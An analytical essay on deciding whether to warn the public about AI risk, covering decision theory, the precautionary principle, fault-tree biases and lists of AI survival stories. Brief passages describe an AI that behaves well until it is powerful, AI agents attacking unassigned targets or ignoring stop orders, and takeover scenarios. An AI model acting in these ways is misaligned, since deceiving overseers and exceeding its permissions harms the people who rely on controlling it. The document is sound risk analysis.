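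In Roulston and Smith's model, a steady level of disobedience doesn't change the best threshold for issuing a warning, because people who ignore a warning also save the cost of acting on it. The threshold rises when false alarms make people less likely to obey. It is about 30% when a precaution costs 1% of the possible loss, forecasters are often very confident, and the public is only slightly impatient with false alarms. Under those conditions, warning at a probability of 30% instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half. In a simpler version of the model, the best threshold for cheap precautions is about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather.

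This argument for keeping quiet until the evidence is stronger is probably weaker for AI. The benefit of a higher threshold falls below 5% when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very impatient, because forecasters then hardly ever say anything that people will act on. AI is probably closer to this case, since its nature is so uncertain. The model also assumes a long series of warnings about similar events, in which trust preserved today is useful next month. Preserving trust matters much less if the danger comes only once and can't be reversed.

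Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability and letting each listener decide what to do. Forecasters who only say "warning" or "no warning" have to guess how burdensome precautions are for their audience and how many false alarms it will tolerate. A forecaster who says "10%" avoids both guesses, and nobody can fairly call the forecast a false alarm if nothing happens. Clark's admission that he can't rule out a disaster has the same advantage.

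### What a study is worth

People can warn now, keep quiet, or do a study first and warn only if it finds danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. The average loss from keeping quiet is then 10. Warning now reduces the average loss to 7, with 2 from the warning itself and 5 from the half of the harm it fails to avert. A study adds a loss of 0.1, detects a real danger 80% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time.

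In 100 such situations, AI would be dangerous in 10 and harmless in 90. The study would correctly flag 8 of the dangerous cases and wrongly flag 9 of the harmless ones, so a positive result would mean a 47% chance of danger (8 out of 17). After a negative result, the chance would be 2.4% (2 out of 83), which is below the 4% threshold. People should therefore warn after a positive result and stay silent after a negative one. On average, this costs:

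- 0.1 for the study;
- 0.34 for warnings, because there is a 17% chance of giving one at a cost of 2;
- 4 for dangers that the study catches, because there is an 8% chance of losing 50;
- 2 for dangers that the study misses, because there is a 2% chance of losing 100.

The total is 6.44, so studying first is better than warning now. Not counting the cost of the study, people expect to be better off by 0.66, which is the value of information. A perfect study would be worth 1.8.

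All of this assumes that the result arrives before the point of no return. If it arrives too late, people have stayed silent while they waited and have also paid for the study, which costs 10.1. If *q* is the chance that the result arrives in time, studying first is better than warning now when

6.44*q* + 10.1(1 − *q*) < 7

This is true only if *q* is more than about 85%. The threshold is high because, compared with warning now, a timely study saves only 0.56, while a late one loses 3.1. Even a perfect study would need about a 65% chance of arriving in time.

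The 85% figure also depends on people being unable to see the point of no return coming. If they could, they would wait until the last safe moment and then warn even without a result. The loss from a late study would then be 7.1 instead of 10.1, and studying first would need only about a 15% chance of a timely result to be worthwhile. This is a good reason to put a deadline in a conditional commitment. A company could promise to warn the public on a certain date unless its research had found reassuring evidence by then. For AI, though, nobody knows when the last safe moment is, so the deadline would have to be early.

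Now suppose the chance of danger is 30%. The table below compares the two cases. Its "study first" column assumes that the result arrives on time and that people act on it.

| Chance of danger | Stay silent | Warn now | Study first | Chance of danger after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 6.44 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | 18.72 | 8.7% |

At 30%, even a negative result leaves the probability of danger at 8.7%, more than twice the threshold. People should warn whatever the study finds, so waiting for the result has no value. They can still do the research for other reasons, such as finding out which precautions work.

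This study can change the decision only if people start with a probability between about 0.5% and 16%. Below that range, even a positive result would not justify a warning. Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, is above the range and would have no reason to wait for the study. Robin Hanson, who put the chance of a sudden AI takeover at much less than 1%, might have no reason to run it. A better study would be useful to more people. For someone who starts at 30%, a perfect study would reduce the cost to 15.7, but it would need about a 91% chance of arriving in time to be worth waiting for.

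People who ask for more research before a warning should be able to name a result that would change their minds and say when they expect to have it.

### Steps that people cannot take back

Economists have a more general argument for waiting, from the study of land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea that putting off a step has value when it can't be undone and people will know more later. Economists call this quasi-option value, or simply option value.

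The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that could become farmland. Farmers know roughly what the land would produce, but nobody knows what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest brings total benefits of 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting for one period and then clearing it brings 140. At even odds, committing now to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230, because the owners can clear the forest if it turns out to contain nothing special. In this example, waiting is also better than clearing the forest immediately, because owners who have already cleared it can't benefit from learning that it was valuable.

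Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), say that irreversibility reduces the benefits of a step but doesn't rule it out. Delay is useful only if research can reduce people's ignorance. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that, in a simple choice between full development and none, the option value can't be greater than the value of the information.

The few estimates of how large option value is in practice differ a lot. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted a discount of over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement if they had to commit immediately instead of taking a year to learn more. But a study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world.

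With AI, both sides can appeal to option value, because they disagree about which step is irreversible. People who want to study first worry about using up public trust or passing laws that are hard to repeal, while those who want to warn now worry about building or releasing a system that nobody can recall. The OECD finds the same problem in climate policy, where governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions but can't undo the warming if they wait.

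But some of these steps are harder to reverse than others. A scientist who tells the public that the danger is unknown can give an update next month. Legislators can repeal a ban, although companies may have closed laboratories and lost staff by then. An open release is permanent, so option value is a better argument for delaying a release than for delaying a mild warning.

### Learning while a technology spreads

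*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses this reasoning to calculate how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In the model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, such as mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage will be.

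Society learns by waiting, because every quiet year makes it less likely that there will be a disaster. If the initial probability is *μ* and a disaster would arrive at a rate of *λ* per year, then after *t* years without one the probability has fallen to

*μe*^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ* + *μe*^(−*λt*))

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years before it happens, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. They also assume that half the industries using AI could not switch back, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times what an industry produces.

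In this example, the safest industries should adopt AI first and the others should follow, slowly at first and then faster as people become more confident. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. People should adopt the better technology more slowly because it does more damage when things go wrong, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years of delay hardly matter. If the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

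Companies would adopt AI too quickly on their own, because they don't pay for all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax AI most heavily in the industries where the unpaid damage is largest. If that is impractical, governments could keep AI out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

The paper describes its model as a first attempt that should be interpreted with caution. The model is about how widely people use a technology, so it doesn't cover a system that escapes during training. Its growth rates are also far lower than what people who expect superintelligence have in mind. And it assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how few industries use AI.

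Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that last assumption. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also doing damage of 4 in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But if full use reveals whether AI is harmful and people can then stop, there is a 70% chance of gaining another 1 in the second period. The average total gain is 0.5, so people should adopt AI quickly even though they expect to lose at first.

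If people can't stop using AI once they have started, Gans's advice depends on what they expect of it. Someone who expects AI to be good on balance should slow down, in case it isn't. Someone who is moderately pessimistic may do best to allow a little use, because otherwise they would never find out if they were wrong.

Which model is better depends on the harm. Teachers can't find out what chatbots do to a class without letting some students use them. Gans is mostly concerned with harms of this type, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument doesn't apply to a loss of human control, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. In both models, a period without apparent harm is reassuring. That would be a mistake if a very dangerous AI behaved well until it was powerful enough not to, as Anthropic has warned it might.

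### Choosing without probabilities

Many people would object that nobody knows the 10%, the 30% or the 20% in these calculations. But Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that leaving out catastrophes with unknown odds, such as runaway AI, may seriously skew an analysis. Decision theorists have therefore devised rules that need only a list of the possible outcomes and how bad each would be.

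In the earlier example, warning leads to a loss of 52 if AI is dangerous, with 2 from the warning itself and 50 from the harm it fails to avert. If AI is benign, the loss is 2. Silence leads to a loss of 100 if AI is dangerous and 0 if it is benign. The last column shows a further possibility, which we can ignore for now.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign | A warning would start a race |
|---|---|---|---|
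| Warn | 52 | 2 | 150 |
| Stay silent | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The worst outcome is 52 for warning and 100 for silence, so people should warn under the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome.

Under the least-regret rule, an option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. Warning has a regret of 2 if AI is benign, while staying silent has a regret of 48 if AI is dangerous. People who want to keep their largest possible regret small should also warn.

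The worst-case and least-regret rules can lead to different choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. In one theory the chemical saves the lake, in another the lake recovers anyway, and in a third it dies regardless. The worst-case rule favors doing nothing, because adding the chemical risks the worst outcome, a dead lake and harmed animals. The least-regret rule favors adding the chemical, because the largest regret would come from losing a lake that people could have saved. Both choices seem cautious, so a careful person still has to choose between avoiding the worst outcome and avoiding the largest regret.

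In the last column, a warning that AI is extremely powerful might convince rival governments that they must build it first. There is a precedent, since fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the American bomb project. Suppose the loss from a race after a warning would be 150, and the loss from silence in the same situation would be 60. The worst outcome of warning is now 150, compared with 100 for silence, and the largest regret is 90, compared with 48. Under both rules, people should now stay silent.

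Treating every column as equally likely doesn't avoid this problem. With two columns, the average loss is 27 for warning and 50 for silence. With three, it is 68 for warning and about 53 for silence. As with Alexander's rule of assuming 50%, the better choice depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

Using probabilities would make the answer less sensitive to unlikely outcomes. If there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and the chance of a race comes out of the remaining 90%, warning is still the better choice as long as the chance of a race is below about 3.4%. Under the worst-case and least-regret rules, the possibility of a race decides the answer even if its chance is one in a million. To avoid absurd results, people who use these rules have to leave out very unlikely outcomes, which requires a rough judgment of probability. The rules can also give the wrong answer if the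 list of outcomes omits something important.

#### Looking for a better plan

Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes robust decision making as using computers to test plans against a huge number of plausible futures, to make better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts focus less on choosing the best plan from a fixed list than on finding the conditions that make a plan fail and trying to improve it.

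One measure of a plan's robustness, listed in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change*, is the share of scenarios in which the plan meets a set standard. Suppose people would accept any loss up to 70. With only the first two columns, warning is acceptable in both, while silence fails if AI is dangerous. With all three columns, each option fails once.

The analysts would then ask why the warning fails. It frightens rivals into competing, so perhaps governments could talk privately and agree on inspections before making a public statement. This would be slower and need more diplomacy, so suppose the losses are 60 if AI is dangerous, 5 if it is benign and 70 if a warning would otherwise start a race. The new plan is acceptable in all three cases, and it has the least bad worst outcome and the smallest regret. These numbers are invented, like the others, but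 they show why arguing about whether to warn may be less useful than designing a warning that does less harm.

This method has problems too. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether it seems sensible only because people secretly rely on probabilities. Counting the scenarios in which a plan succeeds looks a lot like treating them as equally likely. They also ask why anyone should settle for a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. One possible answer is that the best plan for one future is often terrible in another. But people still have to decide what counts as good enough. If they could accept a cost of at most 55, the new plan would fail in two of the three cases.

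### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers have their own rule for acting without good probabilities, the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The 1992 Rio Declaration gives a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity.

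*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong version of the principle is useless because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to protect patients from side effects also leaves them exposed to the disease. The race in the table is the same kind of problem, because warning and staying silent might both do great harm.

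Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new, and they tend to believe that nature is benign and human inventions are dangerous. They focus on risks that come easily to mind, and think about how bad an outcome would be without considering how likely it is. They also forget that a new rule can have side effects. Films have made a robot uprising very easy to imagine, and people can't see a medicine that nobody invented. Many of these habits could therefore affect people who fear AI, but that doesn't show that the fear is wrong.

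Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein is attacking a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Randall's point that the objection works only if any risk at all triggers the principle, and if the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the risks were far from equal. This reply is good when precautions are easy and safe, but weaker when a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe, as it might in a race. People can still compare the two dangers if they accept that a precaution should not increase the overall danger, but they then need some idea of how likely each danger is.

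#### Gardiner's limited version

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, based on the work of John Rawls. People should follow the worst-case rule only when four conditions hold:

1. They have no reliable way to estimate how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
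4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. A homeowner gives up a little money, which they will hardly miss, to avoid a ruinous loss.

These conditions remove the most obvious objections to the worst-case rule. Suppose someone must choose between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and another that yields either 15 or 5. The worst-case rule favors the first, which seems foolish if the person could easily live with 5. Under Gardiner's principle, the rule wouldn't apply here, because the person cares about the chance of 15 and the worst outcome is bearable.

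Hopster writes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". But people who can't estimate a threat's probability may find it just as hard to agree on whether it is realistic, as LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio shows.

Some critics say that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that treating unknown outcomes as equally likely and averaging them leads to the same choices where the principle applies, and also works elsewhere. A defender can reply that assuming equal odds creates an illusion of knowledge and gives no special weight to catastrophe. As the table showed, the assumption can also lead to a different answer when someone adds a column. The worst-case rule has the same weakness, though, so this last point doesn't help Gardiner much.

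Others doubt that one rule could describe what careful people do. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that the various precautions people use in navigation together match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Martin Peterson claims to have proved that any serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions for rational choice. Randall replied that the proof assumes people can list every outcome and at least compare their probabilities, which they can't do when they need the principle. This reply may no longer be enough, because Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) extends Peterson's results to deep uncertainty.

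Sunstein and Gardiner disagree less than their arguments suggest. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) still calls the worst-case rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off. But he finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

Whether Gardiner's conditions hold for AI depends on the kind of alarm. Hardly anyone would miss what they gave up by honestly stating in public that nobody knows what AI is, so Gardiner's principle supports this sort of warning quite well if loss of control is a realistic possibility. But a long halt could delay new medicines and other benefits that many people care about a great deal. The second condition then fails for anyone who expects those benefits to be large. It holds only for someone who thinks that no benefit could make up for even an unknown chance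 of extinction. People who take that view also have to show that a halt would not lead to a secret race or some other disaster that they would find equally unacceptable.

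## Whether the possibilities can be listed at all

People might leave disasters other than a secret race off their list. Such omissions are also a problem for the plan to study each possibility, because researchers can only study what somebody has thought of.

Adding a catch-all entry for "something not on this list" makes any list of possibilities logically complete. But nobody can design an experiment to study "something else", and people are bad at judging how likely it is.

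### Why counting entries goes wrong

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines that a hundred-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth and somebody lists what might happen. The aliens might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium for their reactor, convert everyone to their religion or settle on Venus, or they might have died long ago. The list continues with dozens more stories like these, and in the last one the aliens kill everyone. If there are 100 entries, that outcome seems to have a 1% chance, and adding another 100 harmless stories would make it seem to have a 0.5% chance.

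The mistake is to give every entry the same weight when some are much more likely than others and some include many more specific possibilities. Alexander's example of a very narrow entry is that the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years. "The aliens want to study us" includes a huge number of equally detailed stories.

The same trick can make a danger look almost certain. Somebody could divide the lethal entry into 99 ways of killing everyone and put all the peaceful visits into one entry. Avoiding both errors requires keeping an entry's total probability the same when dividing it. If a lethal visit has a 5% chance, the chances of all the ways it could happen must add up to 5%.

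Lists about AI often have the further fault of overlapping entries. "AI cures diseases", "AI tutors children", "AI writes software" and "AI escapes human control" could all happen in the same decade, though the first three look like alternatives to the fourth.

### What people miss when a branch is missing

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail. It divides a failure into its possible causes, then divides those causes further. A fault tree for radioactive waste in a salt mine, for example, has branches for a meteorite, a volcano, accidental drilling and a badly sealed shaft. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 on whether people notice what such a tree leaves out.

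Researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays were due to each cause. A group of 93 students saw a tree diagram with six named causes: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a catch-all category, "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

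Students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in the catch-all and 39 under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree left out those three branches should therefore have put about 47 in the catch-all, but they put only 14 there. The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics.

| Who judged | Missing branches | Failures put in the catch-all (out of 100) | Failures that belonged there |
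|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5 | 44.1 |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience and knew that cars have ignition systems, but they still gave the catch-all category less than half the share it should have received. People mostly assigned the missing failures to the causes that were listed. Among the students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars failed to start less often.

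The last column of the table comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depended on the diagram, but not which estimates were right. The original paper, *Fault trees*, also reports that people judged a cause more important when the researchers split it into two branches. Someone listing the dangers of AI could make one look bigger by splitting it in two, without writing anything false.

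*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons why people give the catch-all too little probability. Roughly, the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), the labels may be unclear (ambiguity), or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). That trust would be fairly sensible with cars, because many people know how cars fail. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence, so a tidy list of AI futures probably deserves less trust than readers will give it.

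Experts also leave branches out of their own lists. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers didn't realize that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so average yearly damage went up. The engineers knew about cargo doors, cables and rivers, but they missed how one part of a system could affect another, or how people would react to a safety measure. A list with separate entries for AI as a tool, an institution and an agent could easily miss dangers of this kind, such as thousands of simple tools that all fail together.

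### Sorting possibilities without probabilities

The philosopher Gregor Betz has a method for working with a list of possibilities when nobody can assign them reliable probabilities. In *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), he argues that labeling some outcomes "possible" is too crude. Planners who count only what has been shown to be possible will miss most surprises, while those who count everything that hasn't been ruled out will have to plan for many fantasies.

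Betz would sort the outcomes into three classes instead. An outcome is shown to be possible if it is consistent with everything people already know, though it may still be unlikely. It is shown to be impossible if it conflicts with what they know. The remaining outcomes have been described, but nobody has shown whether they are possible.

Ruling something out can take a lot of work. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) cites, among other examples, reviews of whether particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider could endanger the Earth. Physicists concluded that the collisions couldn't, partly because cosmic rays have caused more energetic ones for billions of years. Climate scientists have also examined several versions of a runaway greenhouse effect, and one group found that it could robustly rule out the most extreme.

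The table applies the three classes to AI.

| Class | Example | What a decision maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be possible | AI agents attack a company that nobody told them to attack | Reject any plan that can't cope with it |
| Shown to be impossible | AI progress stops before AI can win a gold medal in olympiad mathematics | Drop it, unless the evidence against it turns out to be wrong |
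| Not settled | AI takes control from people permanently; people keep control of a superintelligence permanently | Pay for research to settle it, and take cheap precautions in the meantime |

The last row contains the central claims of both sides. People who call an AI takeover a fantasy have not shown that it is impossible, and people who expect to keep a superintelligence under control have not shown that this is possible, so neither side can fairly place the whole burden of proof on the other.

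A cautious government looking for the worst case might include unsettled outcomes, while a bolder one might not. Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who stresses that where people draw the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as their decision rule. The race in the earlier table is an example.

It is also hard to show that something is possible. A story can be vivid and coherent but still contradict a fact that its writer didn't check, and a computer model usually includes assumptions that its makers know are false. Betz suggests that in some fields, simulations may be more useful for thinking up new scenarios than for confirming them. The same is probably true of written scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

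In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav prefers a less demanding test, under which an outcome counts as possible if it is consistent with approximate knowledge of the basic way things are. This works reasonably well for the climate, because scientists understand the basic physics. No theory of how advanced AI would behave is as well established, so the test would rule out very little about it.

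Katzav also describes how a whole field can leave out a serious possibility. In leading climate models around 2010, the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse this century only if scientists added about ten times the best estimate of the fresh water that had caused past collapses. Anyone who treated the models' range of results as the full list of possibilities would have left out a collapse, even though collapses had happened before. The models also shared many assumptions, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. AI forecasters who read the same papers and one another's scenarios may also agree because they share assumptions.

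The philosopher Corey Dethier defends the use of probabilities here, arguing that a simplified model can still be reliable and that critics need to find specific faults in each case. Katzav replies that climate scientists can usually work out how much a fault matters only by using the same models. This problem is likely to be worse for AI, since no model, even a flawed one, has successfully predicted how a superintelligence behaves.

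### Building a complete list from an argument

Logic offers a way to write a list that can't leave anything out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from a short argument that AI will destroy humanity:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The two premises together imply that humanity won't survive AI, so at least one of them must be false in any future where it does. The philosophers ask how each premise could fail, and arrive at four survival stories.

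| Survival story | Premise that fails | Main obstacle | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard | 1 | Rapid progress, and the money and talent behind it | Very little |
| **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research | 1 | Every country would have to give up the benefits | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| **Alignment:** AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity | 2 | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI | Cooperate with AI so that it is happy to coexist |
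| **Oversight:** people detect and disable dangerous AI | 2 | Safety measures would have to be extraordinarily reliable | Prevent accidents and monitor AI closely |

This helps explain why people who want to study AI disagree with people who want to sound the alarm. Someone counting on a ban needs the public to be worried, while someone counting on alignment or oversight mostly needs research. Someone who expects a technical plateau has little reason to study AI or sound the alarm.

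Cappelen and colleagues also use the list to challenge people who dismiss the idea of AI killing everyone as speculative. They ask these critics to say which survival story they believe, and each story has problems of its own. Humanity needs only one of the four to come true, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. To get it below 1%, each story would need about a 68% chance. These numbers are only illustrations, but someone who considers the danger negligible has to be quite confident in at least some of the stories.

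However, only the division into two premises covers every possibility. The four stories are the ones the philosophers consider most likely. A world war might also stop AI research, and that is neither a scientific barrier nor a ban. The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that AI systems with good goals might hold back the dangerous ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth story in their replies to critics. They also accepted that leaving out ways to survive makes their estimate of the risk an upper bound.

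They doubt that it is much too high, though, and compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host thinks of illness, a better party or a canceled babysitter, and it would be strange if something else kept the friend away. But people have seen guests miss hundreds of parties, while nobody has seen humanity survive a superintelligence. The fault-tree experiment is another reason for doubt, because the mechanics gave the catch-all category too little probability even though they had seen many cars fail to start.

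The list still makes the catch-all easier to handle. Somebody can complete the list again by adding "premise 1 fails for some other reason" and "premise 2 fails for some other reason". People then know that AI never becomes extremely powerful in the first case, and that it does in the second but humanity survives anyway.

The list doesn't cover every bad outcome, because Cappelen and colleagues count only extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failing to survive. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objected that competition with AI might leave people alive but with unacceptably low wellbeing. They agreed that their definition leaves this out. They also mention that a race to build AI might lead to a nuclear war between the United States and China before anyone has built a powerful system.

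*TASRA* (2023) gives a broader list, intended to be complete, that sorts the harms AI could do to society into six types. One type covers harms for which no single institution is mainly responsible. The other five depend on what the technology's creators intended and whether it is serving those intentions. People can use these categories without knowing what kind of thing AI is, and a harm no one has thought of yet would still belong in one of them. But someone could know which category a future harm will fall into and still have no idea what it will be.

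A list of possibilities can be made complete by pairing a claim with its negation, but the negation is too broad to study as a single possibility. For example, "AI is an agent with its own goals" and "AI is not an agent with its own goals" together cover every possibility, and the second includes hammers, stock markets and things that have no name yet. To study it, researchers have to divide it up, and they can leave something out when they do.

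### Dragons

The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks some lists of possibilities are useless because their entries have no clear meaning. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, he compares people who fear superintelligence to sailors who have an old map marked "here be dragons" and pack magic spells, when the real dangers are storms and sharks. He asks where you would start if someone told you that "we must study and classify dragons".

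Rao criticizes words such as "sentience", "intentionality" and "general intelligence", especially with "super" in front. He thinks people take a vague idea of their own minds and imagine more of it. For example, they reason that if thinking 2 moves ahead is part of intelligence, thinking 30 moves ahead must be part of superintelligence. By that measure, he says, a printed bus schedule that runs for 1,000 moves before it repeats is smarter than anyone who can't memorize it. Rao accepts ordinary fears about AI, such as a faulty software update that makes a fleet of cars crash. He also allows that the vague words may refer to something real that nobody can describe properly yet.

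This is a good reason to rewrite some entries but not to give up on the list. Researchers can test whether a system keeps working toward a result after people tell it to stop, or whether it attacks computers it was never told to attack, even if they may have nowhere to start on whether AI has "intentions of its own". They can record how existing AI systems behave, while sailors had no dragons to examine. The accident at OpenAI is worth studying whether or not those agents had intentions in any deeper sense.

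Rao admits that a spear made for dragons also works on sharks, though he calls this an accident. But a captain who doesn't know what is in the water can deliberately choose a spear instead of spells, because a spear works on many different animals. Robust actions similarly work even against dangers that nobody has described correctly.

### Abilities that nobody can spell out

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) gives a different reason why the list may never be complete. He argues that people should expect to fail to anticipate what a superintelligence could do, because it would see possibilities that they don't.

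He illustrates this with the atomic bomb. Someone who had never heard of nuclear physics would find it absurd that two lumps of metal, each small enough for a person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, was sure the bomb would never go off. A few decades earlier, almost nobody could have put such a weapon on a list of future dangers.

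Skeptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen thinks there are three obstacles to giving one:

- If a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence.
- A really convincing argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster.
- The most convincing argument would be a workable plan for killing everyone, which sensible people don't want to write or publish.

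When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could explain which materials might sustain a chain reaction and why it would explode. Nobody can give a similar explanation for an invention that only a superintelligence would think of.

Nielsen's argument explains why the lack of a specific scenario isn't evidence of safety, but that lack isn't evidence of danger either. If we can't foresee how a superintelligence might attack, we also can't foresee what defenses it might invent for people it was helping. Concluding that AI is dangerous still requires some evidence that it would be both hostile and hard to resist, though that evidence doesn't have to include the details of an attack. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster, for example, can be almost certain of losing without being able to name the winning move.

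### Which side an incomplete list helps

An incomplete list is a serious problem for a plan to study each possibility and then relax if the results are good. Suppose people think there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless, a 10% chance of each of three named dangers, and a 10% chance of a danger that nobody has listed. Researchers then prove that none of the three named dangers is real. That leaves the 60% chance of harmless AI and the 10% chance of an unlisted danger, so the chance of danger is now 10 out of 70, or about 14%. This is well above the 4% warning threshold in the earlier example, even though every study had the best possible result.

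If people had started with a 69% chance that AI was harmless and only a 1% chance of an unlisted danger, the same results would have left a 1.4% chance of danger, and they could have stayed silent. The decision therefore depends on how likely they think the catch-all is. No study examined the catch-all, and people tend to underestimate it.

Alarms about a single danger have a similar problem. In the first example, a warning about one of the named dangers covers only a quarter of the risk. If it leads to precautions that work only against that danger, such as filters that stop chatbots from helping to make biological weapons, the other three quarters remain, and people may feel safer than they are. Slovic and colleagues also note that just discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows.

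A halt would prevent the unlisted dangers of a new AI system as well as the listed ones, so supporters of a halt don't need a complete list of what AI might do. They still need to consider the effects of the halt itself, and a list of those also needs a catch-all for effects no one has identified.

An honest statement that nobody knows what AI is remains valid if the list of possibilities turns out to be incomplete, because that is part of what the speaker meant. General precautions also remain fairly useful. A hospital that can still treat patients when its computers stop working has some protection against a cyberattack, a faulty update and a rogue AI, and its managers don't have to predict which will happen first.

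People who prefer to study the possibilities can also try to measure how many they have missed, using ecologists' method for estimating the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two teams separately list the dangers of a technology. One lists 20 and the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's dangers, so if it also found half of all the dangers, the total is 30. Together the teams have listed 25, which leaves about 5 that neither has thought of. The method is only reliable if the teams think independently. If they had trained at the same laboratory, they might share 14 entries instead of 10, and their combined list of 21 would look almost complete.

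## What past alarms cost and what they achieved

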